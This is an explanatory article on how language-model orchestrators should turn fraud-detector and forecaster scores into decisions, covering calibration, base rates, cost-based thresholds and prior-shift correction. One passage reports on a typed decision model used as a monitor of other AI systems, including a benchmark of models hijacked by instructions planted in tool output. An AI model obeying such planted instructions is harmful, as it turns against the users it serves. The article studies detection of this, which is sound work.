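# How language model orchestrators handle scores, thresholds and base rates from detectors and forecasters

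## What a detector or forecaster hands over, and how it should lead to an action

A large language model is a program that has learned from text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Companies now often use one as an orchestrator, which calls more specialised models as tools, reads their outputs, and chooses or recommends an action. These specialised models are called narrow models, and each is built for a single prediction task, such as spotting card fraud, scoring a patient's risk or forecasting demand. A narrow model usually returns a number, called a score. Statisticians and decision theorists settled long ago how a score should lead to an action, and the procedure fits in a few lines of code. But an orchestrator receives the score as text, mixed with other text, and nothing in this setup forces it to follow the procedure.

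When a customer pays by card, for example, the orchestrator calls a fraud detector and must then block the payment or let it through. Stripe's documentation page *Radar fraud scores for Issuing authorizations* describes such a call, in which a card issuer requests a score and a risk level before it approves or declines the transaction. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) built a full system of this kind on simulated mobile-money payments. A classifier made of decision trees scored every payment. For uncertain cases, a language model (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024) fetched the score through a tool, examined further evidence and returned a verdict.

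### Four outputs that look alike

If the tool returns 0.9, 90 or the word "high", the orchestrator first needs to know what kind of output it is.

When an orchestrator receives only a label, someone has already chosen the cut-off that turned the narrow model's number into a word. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that the default label comes from cutting a probability at 0.5 or a decision score at 0, and warns that this default is most likely not optimal. A label can also mean that no check was completed. Stripe's detector, Radar, sorts payments into normal, elevated and high risk, but Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* lists two more values, for payments that Radar did not evaluate and for evaluations that failed. In the sample records for both, the payment goes through.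 An orchestrator that looks only for the word "high" would treat a failed evaluation the same as a normal-risk result.

Raw anomaly scores measure, on their own scale, how far a case is from the ordinary. In a typical example from Sharma's pipeline, an autoencoder (a small neural network) learns to compress and rebuild legitimate payments, and the score is the mean squared error of the rebuilt payment. A larger error means a more unusual payment. The scale has no upper limit, so a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%.

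Vendors' scores often look more like probabilities than they are. Stripe's Radar scores run from 0 to 99, with elevated risk starting at 65 by default and high risk at 75, but Stripe nowhere equates a score of 75 with a 75% chance of fraud. Stripe also has a different score for card authorisations, where anything above 25 is high risk, so a 30 is high risk on that scale but well below Radar's default threshold for elevated risk. For a small subset of payments, Stripe deliberately alters the reported score to measure how well its models perform, which an orchestrator could not detect however carefully it read the score.

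If a fraud score is a calibrated probability, about 90% of the payments that score 0.9 turn out to be fraudulent. The number alone doesn't show whether a score is calibrated, and the name of the field may mislead. Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, tested a new class of commercial models that answer a fixed question about a text with a probability for each possible answer. The responses also include a field called "confidence". Weisser and Lukassen didn't use it, because it measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not how likely the answer is to be correct.

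Forecasters add a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Suppose a forecaster predicts 420 disputed payments tomorrow, with a 90% interval from 310 to 560. The 90% is the interval's coverage, which means that over many such forecasts, the true count should fall inside the range about nine times in ten. It is not the probability of 420. If the review team can handle 500 cases, the orchestrator needs the chance of more than 500, but the interval gives only bounds on it. If 420 is the median and 5% of the probability lies on each side of the interval, that chance is between 5% and 50%.

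### Calibration and ranking

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N scored cases into bins of similar score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases n_b in its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of positives in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Suppose a detector scores 900 payments near 0.02, of which 9 are fraudulent, and 100 payments near 0.5, of which 20 are. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.30, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. The ECE is small even though most of the payments anyone would act on are in the bin that is off by 30 percentage points, because harmless cases dominate the average when the event is rare. The ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn, a choice that papers rarely justify, as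 *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting fraud as 1 and no fraud as 0. A model minimises its expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. But a low score can make a model look better than it is. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a model which gives every case the same probability, the overall frequency, is perfectly calibrated and useless. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, such a model has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0099, even though it cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

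That ability is ranking quality, and the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for one no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, even though doing so ruins calibration.

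A routine step in training produces this in practice. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignancy. They trained some models on the original data and others on data they had rebalanced by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating synthetic ones, which is a popular remedy when positives are scarce. All the models ranked held-out patients about equally well (AUROC 0.79 to 0.80), but those trained on rebalanced data overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four, so a true risk of 20% would appear as roughly 50%. At treatment thresholds of 0.3 and above, acting on these models was worse than treating nobody.

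Fraud is much rarer than 20%, so the distortion can be larger. Sharma weighted fraudulent payments in training by the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent ones, which works much like duplicating them. The classifier ranked payments well. Its average precision, a measure of how densely fraud fills the top of the list, was 0.77, compared with about 0.001 for a random order. But 103,165 test payments received scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and only 184 of them were fraudulent. If those scores had been calibrated, at least 20,000 would have been fraudulent. An orchestrator that read a score of 0.6 from this detector as a 60% chance of fraud would overestimate the chance by two orders of magnitude, even if it reasoned correctly from the score.

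When current language models do the scoring themselves, they too can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. In November 2026, Weisser and Lukassen asked 25 systems whether a customer's message expressed an intention to leave. GPT-6.2 Sol ranked the messages well (AUROC 0.99) and was well calibrated (ECE 0.03). The small open model Qwen3.5-9B also ranked them well (AUROC 0.91) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.24). The test had only 317 rows, but a calibration gap that large is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

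How much miscalibration matters depends on how the scores are used. If investigators can examine fifty payments a day, they would naturally pick the fifty with the highest scores, whatever scale the scores are on. Blocking payments is different because each payment is decided on separately. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking measures suit a fixed quota, while case-by-case decisions need measures that also test the probabilities.

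### From an alert to a probability

Suppose the detector in the example returns only an alert. Its sensitivity, the share of fraudulent payments that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that it flags, is 5%. The base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent, is 1%. How likely is a flagged payment to be fraudulent?

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

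posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alert is when fraud is present than when it is absent, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a probability of 2 / 13 = 15.4%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15.4%, are real.

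So a good detector's alerts are mostly false, because legitimate payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. The invented figures are fairly close to commercial ones. On a documentation page it has since retired, Stripe said that 10–15% of flagged card authorisations were truly fraudulent when its tools aimed at preventing fraud, and 25–30% when they aimed at approving as many payments as possible.

The calculation applies to an alert whose error rates are known. A calibrated probability already includes the base rate of the population on which it was calibrated, so it needs no adjustment unless that rate has changed. Applying the 1% base rate again to a calibrated 15.4% would shrink it to about 0.2%. This is one reason an orchestrator needs to know whether it has received a label or a probability.

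### From a probability to an action

A probability of 15.4% does not yet say what to do. Let c_FP be the cost of blocking a legitimate payment (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of letting a fraudulent one through (a false negative), and let p be the probability of fraud. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and passing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Blocking is at least as good when

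(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrongly blocked payment costs 100 and a missed fraud costs 1,000, the threshold is 100 / 1,100 = 0.091. The flagged payment's probability of fraud is above that, so the orchestrator should block it, because the expected cost is about 85 for blocking and 154 for passing. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5 and the same payment should pass on the same evidence.

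The rule entered machine learning largely through Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which observed that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate. *The threshold model revisited* traces the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same ratio from the loss and profit of treatment. A threshold also implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each correct detection. At a threshold of 0.091, the card issuer accepts up to ten wrongly blocked payments for each fraud stopped.

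Finding the costs is the hard part. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* counts the amount of the payment, any further misuse of the card and some reputational damage as costs of a missed fraud. A false alarm annoys the customer whose payment is blocked, and someone has to investigate it. Both costs must also be measured from the same baseline, as the extra cost of the wrong action over the right one. Elkan points out that a standard credit dataset breaks this rule. Its cost table assigns 0 to refusing a bad borrower and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal.

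Costs also usually vary from case to case. In Elkan's illustration for card payments, refusing a fraud is worth $20, refusing an honest customer costs $20, an approved honest payment earns 2% of its amount, and an approved fraud loses the full amount. The threshold for refusing a payment is then a 15.5% probability of fraud for a $100 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 payment. With a probability of 15.4%, the issuer should narrowly approve the flagged payment if it is for $100 and refuse it if it is for $1,000.

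*Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from the software company Probabl, shows how the choice of threshold affects profit on 284,807 real card payments from two days, 492 of them fraudulent. It assumes a 2% commission, a €10 cost for refusing an honest payment, and a loss of the payment amount plus €20 for accepting a fraudulent one. Under these assumptions, cost-based thresholds fall from about 0.33 for the smallest payments to 0.02 for large ones. The profits below are for the half of the data held out for testing.

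| Decision rule | Profit (€) |
|---|---|
| Accept every payment | 216,525 |
| Detector, default threshold of 0.5 | 235,235 |
| Detector, average of the cost-based thresholds (0.19) | 236,756 |
| Detector, cost-based threshold for each payment | 237,032 |
| Detector, single threshold tuned on profit (0.03) | 238,123 |
| Recalibrated detector, cost-based threshold for each payment | 238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge of which payments are fraudulent | 251,032 |

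Most of the gain comes from having a detector. Moving from the default threshold to the best rule adds about €3,350, which closes roughly a fifth of the remaining gap to the perfect result, and nearly half of that €3,350 requires recalibration. The test half holds just 246 frauds, so the order of the closest rows could easily change on new data. The tuned threshold of 0.03 does well without a separate calibration step, which fits Flores and colleagues' point that picking the best threshold from observed outcomes amounts to recalibrating the model.

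Even so, 0.5 is still the usual threshold. It follows from measuring performance by accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, which gives both kinds of error equal weight. Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three 2024 research conferences they surveyed. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) reviews work on a standard card-fraud benchmark and finds that essentially none of it reports a threshold, which suggests that the researchers kept the software's default. Language models learn from text like this. Commercial practice is more explicit. Stripe recommends different blocking thresholds to card issuers depending on their goal, and for those that want to approve as many payments as possible, it recommends blocking scores above 75.

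### Where a language model can break the chain

The orchestrator can misread the number itself, for example by taking a Radar score of 92 for a 92% chance of fraud, or a reconstruction error for a probability. Even if it reads the number correctly, it may mishandle the base rate, for example by reporting the detector's 90% sensitivity as the probability that the flagged payment is fraudulent. With a forecaster, it may drop the interval and plan only for 420 disputes when 560 is also plausible.

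An orchestrator can also give the tool's output too much weight, by carrying it into the final answer unexamined, or too little, by overruling it on weak grounds. Sharma's language model departed from the thresholded classifier in eight of 60 cases, and in six of those it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Finally, a correct probability of 15.4% leads to a bad decision if the orchestrator compares it with a threshold of 0.5 when the right threshold, given the costs, is 0.091.

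Some of these errors can cancel out. An orchestrator that mistakes the sensitivity for the posterior probability and then applies the default threshold compares 90% with 50% and blocks the payment. With costs of 100 and 1,000, blocking is the right action, so a test that scored only the action would count these two mistakes as a success. If the costs were equal, the same reasoning would block a payment that should have passed.

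## How a score's meaning changes with the population

A probability is calibrated only for a particular population. A fraud detector's score of 0.8 depends partly on what the payment looks like and partly on how common fraud was in the data used for calibration. Where fraud is rarer than in that data, the same score means a lower probability of fraud.

By Bayes' rule, the odds behind a calibrated score are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The base rate belongs to the population and the likelihood ratio to the payment, so one can divide out the old base rate and multiply in the new one:

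new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a developer calibrated a detector on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, and a company uses it where 2% of payments are fraudulent. A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 in the calibration data. The base-rate odds of fraud were 1 in that data and are 2 to 98, or 1/49, at the company. The odds that a payment scoring 0.8 is fraudulent therefore fall from 4 to 4/49, which is a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%.

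Counting gives the same result. Suppose 16% of fraudulent payments and 4% of legitimate ones score 0.8, so that 80% of payments with that score are fraudulent when the two kinds are equally common. Of 10,000 payments at a 2% base rate, 32 of the 200 fraudulent ones and 392 of the 9,800 legitimate ones score 0.8, so about 7.5% of the 424 payments with that score are fraudulent.

This method, called prior-shift correction, accounts for two results in the previous section. In the ovarian tumour study, rebalancing raised the base-rate odds from 1/4 to 1, which explains the roughly fourfold overstatement. Sharma's weighting had the effect of raising the base rate from about 0.1% to 50%, so the correction gives payments scored between 0.2 and 0.8 a fraud probability of about 0.03% to 0.4%. Of those payments, 0.18% were actually fraudulent.

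Some developers plan for this. The email security company Abnormal explains in *calibrating classifiers in reality* that it trains its attack detector on only a small fraction of the safe emails and calibrates the model afterwards. Safe emails outnumber attacks by 100,000 to 1 or more. If a detector calibrated on equal numbers of each were used at that ratio, a score of 0.999 would mean only about a 1% probability of an attack.

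### Two opposite errors

An orchestrator can make the mistake of using the score unchanged in a population where the event is rarer. With the costs from the earlier example, the threshold for blocking a payment is a 9.1% probability of fraud. The payment that scored 0.8 has a 7.5% probability of fraud, so it should pass, at an expected cost of about 75 compared with 92 for blocking it. An orchestrator that treats the score as an 80% probability of fraud blocks the payment.

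An orchestrator can also apply the base rate a second time. Suppose the developer had calibrated the detector on the company's own payments, 2% of which are fraudulent. A score of 0.30 would then mean a 30% chance of fraud, and the payment should be blocked. An orchestrator that adjusts for the rarity of fraud by multiplying the odds by 1/49 gets 0.9% and lets the payment through. That adjustment would be correct for a score calibrated at a 50% base rate, where the base-rate odds are 1. The orchestrator has in effect assumed balanced calibration data, and it can't check that assumption from the score alone.

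Some evidence suggests that language models tend to give base rates too much weight. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how models judge whether a text is AI-written when the prompt states the share of AI texts. It measures the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where a change in the base rate adds a fixed amount. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, models in five of six families shifted their answers by more than the reference amount. But these models judged the texts themselves, so the experiment does not test whether they would apply the base rate again to a tool's calibrated score.

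### What the correction assumes

The correction is exact only if the old score was calibrated and nothing but the base rate has changed. Fraudulent and legitimate payments must each look as they did before. Researchers call this kind of change label shift or prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier used during an outbreak, when more patients have the disease.

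*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that sorts customer messages. Normally one in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage it is four in ten. The base-rate odds rise sixfold, so a message that had a 30% probability of being a complaint now has a 72% probability. This calculation assumes that people still complain in the same way. After an outage, many would write about the outage in words that were rare in the calibration data, so the likelihood ratios would change too. Fraud detection has the same problem, because fraudsters change their methods when a detector starts to catch them.

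*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies the correction in a system that weighs a supplied text against a language model's own knowledge when the two conflict. On both datasets, calibration error was lowest when the correction used the true base rate. On one, ClashEval, the error was still high because more than the base rate had changed.

The correction also doesn't fix a score that was already wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the adjustment. If the detector's odds were twice as high as they should have been, its 0.8 should have been 0.67, and the corrected 7.5% should have been about 4%.

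### When nobody knows the new base rate

A company that has just installed a detector may not know how much fraud it faces. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed an algorithm, a form of expectation maximisation (EM), that estimates the base rate from the scores alone. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps. The algorithm takes the old base rate as its first estimate. It then corrects every score for the current estimate, uses the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing.

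Suppose a detector calibrated at a 50% base rate returns only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and 24% of the new payments score 0.8. The average score is 34%, which becomes the first new estimate of the base rate. Adjusting the scores to that estimate and averaging them again gives 25%. The next round gives 20%, and the estimates eventually settle at 6.7%.

That answer is right if 20% of legitimate payments score 0.8, as the calibration implies. If 23% actually do, the true base rate is 1.8%, but the algorithm still returns 6.7% because it treats any surplus of high scores as more fraud. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that EM can find the true base rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated, and that a weaker form of calibration is not enough.

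### Calibrated overall, miscalibrated on each task

Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. It is a typed decision model, the class that Weisser and Lukassen tested. TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated.

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev 1.13.0 to detect misbehaviour by other language models, such as complying with a harmful request or obeying an instruction planted in a tool's output. The calibration results cover 31 benchmarks, each with its own definition of failure. On each benchmark, Jev answered a yes-or-no question built from a template.

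Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.047 when they pooled all the cases, and a median of 0.168 within single benchmarks. Small samples explain part of the gap, since even a perfectly calibrated score would have shown an error of about 0.074, but 24 of the 31 benchmarks had larger errors than chance would plausibly produce. Jev still ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905 across individual test files and 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks.

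Jev's average probability over all the test files was 34.4%, close to the true failure rate of 36.2%, but only because errors on individual files cancelled out. The share of failures ranged from 9% to 94% between benchmarks, and Jev's average probability for a file was typically about 12.5 percentage points too high or too low. Jev was calibrated for a mixture of all these tasks, but someone who deploys a detector usually uses it on only one of them.

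Guo and colleagues then compared ways of turning the scores into yes-or-no decisions. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real failures with the share of real failures that are flagged. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Decision rule | Median F1 | Benchmarks where flagging every case did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.706 | 8 of 31 |
| EM correction, starting from a 50% base rate | 0.571 | 18 of 31 |
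| EM correction, starting from Jev's pooled average (34%) | 0.690 | 15 of 31 |
| Threshold fitted on ten labelled cases | 0.793 | 4 of 31 |
| Threshold fitted on half the cases, tested on the other half | 0.822 | 4 of 31 |

The automatic correction made the results worse because its assumptions did not hold. Jev had no training data for these tasks, so both starting values for the old base rate were guesses. The benchmarks also differed in much more than their base rates. On one that tests whether planted text can hijack a model, 46% of the cases were failures, and Jev ranked them well (AUROC 0.95). But so few scored above 0.5 that F1 at that threshold was 0.095. EM treats low scores as evidence that failures are rare, so starting from 50%, it would lower these scores further, when they needed to be raised.

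Fitting a threshold requires much less. If the ranking is good, some point on the scale separates most failures from most other cases, and a few labelled examples are enough to find it roughly. This works whether the scores are off because of the base rate, the wording of the question or something else. On the hijacking benchmark, a fitted threshold raised F1 from 0.095 to 0.928.

Most of the gain came from that benchmark and three others, all labelled by fixed rules. On the eight benchmarks whose labels Guo and colleagues could validate, a threshold fitted on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. Brom and Weigang (2026) give another reason for caution with small samples in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. They chose thresholds that met a target accuracy on labelled data, but in 147 of 190 evaluations these did not reliably meet the target on test cases from the same population. A method with a statistical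 safety margin did so in all 190.

Ten labels would also be of little use for fraud, because at a 2% base rate, ten randomly chosen payments contain no fraud 82% of the time. A threshold that maximises F1 also doesn't reflect the cost of each error or provide the probability needed to calculate the costs for a particular payment.

Iqbal and colleagues had more success with EM on the same version of Jev. They resampled labelled test sets so that only the class frequencies changed, and they used Jev's average prediction on separate data as the old base rate. EM reduced the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254 on a hate-speech dataset and by 2.7 percentage points on financial news. Its effects on three other datasets were not statistically significant. Recalibration on labelled data worked far better, reducing the hate-speech error to 0.071.

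Starting EM from the true class frequencies instead raised the error on both datasets above its uncorrected level. In the financial news dataset, 59.5% of the sentences were neutral, but Jev assigned "neutral" an average probability of only 41%. The "old base rate" in the formula must be the one built into the scores, which can differ from the frequencies in any dataset if the model was never trained on the task.

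A threshold left at its default can also distort comparisons between models. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the share of people with diabetes rose from 21% in the training data to 49.5% in the test data. At a threshold of 0.5, a model given prior knowledge from a language model beat the plain model by 0.089 in F1. Choosing a better threshold for the plain model raised its F1 by 0.166.

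### What has to come with a score

A person or orchestrator interpreting a score needs to know which population it was calibrated on, because populations can differ in more than their base rates. Brom and Weigang set a threshold on Jev's answers to English voice-assistant requests so that 95% of the accepted answers would be correct. The threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales. The requests are translations of one another, so the mix of request types should be much the same everywhere, and a base-rate correction could not have helped. Accuracy also fell below the target when a threshold set on clean text was applied to text with typing errors.

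A product described as "calibrated" may have been calibrated on a population unlike the user's. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) presents openly available decision models whose probabilities the developer adjusted on its own validation mix. A company that uses such a model only on invoices cannot be sure that the adjustment suits invoices.

Correcting a calibrated score for a new population requires the base rate of the calibration data as a number. Weisser and Lukassen's calibration results come from a test set in which 39.4% of the rows expressed an intention to leave. If only 2% of a company's messages did, a calibrated score of 0.8 from that test set would mean a probability of about 11%, assuming the messages were otherwise alike.

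The date matters because base rates change, as they did at the bank after its outage, and the version matters because an update can change the scores. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 early papers and found that every study of the hosted Jev that named a version had used 1.13, so its stability across versions was unknown. By November, Weisser and Lukassen were testing 1.14. Users can request a fixed version, but Guo and colleagues note that TypeSafe does not say how long it will keep old versions available.

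A tool could return all of this with each score, for example "0.80; calibrated October 2026 on card payments, 50% fraudulent; model version 1.13.0". An orchestrator that also has the base rate for its own payments can then calculate the 7.5%. With only the 0.80, it can rank payments but needs its own labelled cases before it can treat the score as a probability.

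## How language models combine base rates with new evidence

An orchestrator that knows a score, the base rate it assumes and the base rate in the orchestrator's own population has enough information to apply Bayes' rule. To reach the right probability, it must be able to do the calculation when given all the numbers, notice that a base rate matters in a case that doesn't look like a statistics exercise, and keep revising its estimate correctly as evidence arrives. Current models are very good at the calculation, but the evidence on the other two abilities is less reassuring and mostly comes from older or smaller models. None of the experiments below gave a language model a score from a narrow model, so applying their results to orchestrators is an extrapolation.

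### Problems that state every number

In a classic exercise, the solver must work out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given the share of women who have the disease and the accuracy of the test. Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave this exercise to early chatbots in March and August 2023 for *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*. ChatGPT-3.5 applied Bayes' rule correctly in March but answered the same prompt wrongly in August. Google's Bard repeated the incidence of cancer as its answer in March but answered correctly in August. GPT-4, tested only in August, also answered correctly.

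The best models of the following year were more reliable. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), Li and Rui gave fifteen models problems that supplied all the numbers. The strongest, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better than people, while weaker models often miscalculated or misunderstood the question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on ten questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five rationally and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

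These problems come from decades of published psychology, so the models' training data could have included both the problems and their solutions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) avoided this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* by inventing new problems. Each of their "worlds" has made-up names for eight classes of protein and random probabilities linking the classes to the results of six experiments. The model receives the base rates, the full description of the world and the results so far, and must give the probability of each class. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and used every class as the hidden answer once in each, for a total of 40 runs.

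None of the five open models computed the probabilities accurately when they had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. By the end of a run, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. The newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. Three of the five could also write out their reasoning before answering. When they did, they came close to the exact probabilities however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

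The models presumably learned the method from textbooks, but they applied it to numbers that no textbook contains, so memorised answers can't explain this result. Such problems are also no longer useful for testing the best models. The three reasoning models have only 26 to 35 billion parameters and already score almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a stronger model to do better.

Reasoning before answering seems to matter most to how well a model combines a base rate with new evidence. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* compares a broad set of models with optimal strategies and finds that extended reasoning makes them much better at drawing conclusions from evidence. An operator who turns reasoning off to save time or money may therefore lose much of the model's ability to combine a base rate with a test result. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*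 finds that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem.

Splitting a problem across conversations can also make a model's probabilities inconsistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related probabilities about future events, such as the chance that a film would score at least 95% with critics, and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma-4-31B's in one of 30. An orchestrator that gets a base rate from one model call and a likelihood from another could therefore combine inconsistent numbers.

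### Cases that do not look like exercises

Talboy and Fuller also removed all the numbers from the mammogram problem and still asked for a numerical answer. Bard gave 80%, the test's sensitivity in the numerical version. Both GPT models gave 10%, the incidence of cancer. Talboy and Fuller give 7.7% as the right answer, but that can't follow from an incidence of 10%, because a positive result from a useful test raises the probability of cancer. Bard's answer is the clearer mistake, because it is the test's sensitivity rather than the posterior probability.

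Li and Rui designed a cleaner test, in which the prompt states the base rate but doesn't look like a calculation. In the scenario, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The model reads one description, of a man called Jason, and gives the probability that he is a computer scientist. In a second version, 25 of the professors are in computer science and 75 in the humanities. The description's exact likelihood ratio is unknown, but it should be the same in both versions. The prior odds that Jason is a computer scientist are 3 in the first version and 1/3 in the second, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of 9.

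| Model | Neutral description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by Bayes' rule | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.6 |

Most of the models correctly repeated the base rate when the description was uninformative, but almost ignored it when the description was vivid. When Jason was described as sounding like a computer scientist, GPT-4o gave a 78% chance that he was one if computer scientists were the majority and 74% if they were the minority. If 74% was right, the first figure should have been 96%. People make the same mistake on similar problems, though to a lesser degree.

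Changing one word of the prompt, from "indicate" your probability to "compute" it, made the models work through Bayes' rule. They could do the calculation but hadn't identified that the case called for it. A model that writes out its working by default may well do better, but the experiment didn't test this because none of the six was a reasoning model.

Models did worse when they had to recall the base rate themselves. Li and Rui gave them a description of a graduate student, Adam, who resembled a student of agriculture or veterinary science, which are much smaller fields than business or computer science. The models' probabilities closely followed how similar Adam seemed to students in each field, and tended to be higher for smaller fields. Li and Rui then rewrote the prompt four times, each time pressing the models harder to use Bayes' rule, and only the last version made GPT-4o calculate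 step by step. Even then, it used base rates of 10% to 30% for a field whose base rate it estimated at 2% to 4% when asked directly. Li and Rui recommend stating base rates in the prompt, which for an orchestrator would mean supplying the company's own fraud rate with each case.

These models gave base rates too little weight, but the models in the previous section's experiment on AI-written text mostly gave them too much. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task and the model, so a fixed correction in one direction wouldn't be safe.

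In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) had 25 to 30 people judge each of 210 everyday inferences that are likely but not certain. Eight reasoning models consistently failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers. But people's answers aren't necessarily correct, so the mismatch doesn't show that the models neglected base rates.

### Judging other people's use of base rates

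A model that reviews someone else's estimate must also recognise when that person has used base rates properly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Vitali and Banaji took five experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had run on people in 2019 and repeated them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran more than 5,000 trials under 48 conditions.

Vitali and Banaji tested the models' own reasoning with a scenario in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model first estimated the probability that the man was the doctor. It was then told that the man had performed surgery, or in other sessions that the woman had, and it estimated the probability again. It also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used these shares and the model's first estimate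 to calculate what its second estimate should have been.

Before the surgery was mentioned, Claude typically gave a 67% chance that the man was the doctor, and GPT-4o 73%. In at least 99% of the sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If that were true, anyone who performed surgery would have to be the doctor, so the estimate after the surgery is mentioned should be 100%, whatever the base rate. When Claude estimated the shares first, it answered 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%. GPT-4o also tended to fall short of 100%. People mostly assumed that some nurses perform surgery, and their answers were close to what their own numbers implied.

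Three pilot experiments tested how GPT-4o and Claude judged others. The first described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. Both models answered in every session that the two were equally likely to be doctors, as did 93% of people. The models and the people then rated "Person X", who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, from 1 to 7 on fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The average rating was 2.3 from people, 1.8 from GPT-4o and 1.0 from Claude.

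In the second pilot, the models judged similar claims about butchers, firefighters and construction workers just as harshly, while people judged them more mildly. In the third, which used imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who called the man and woman equally likely. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

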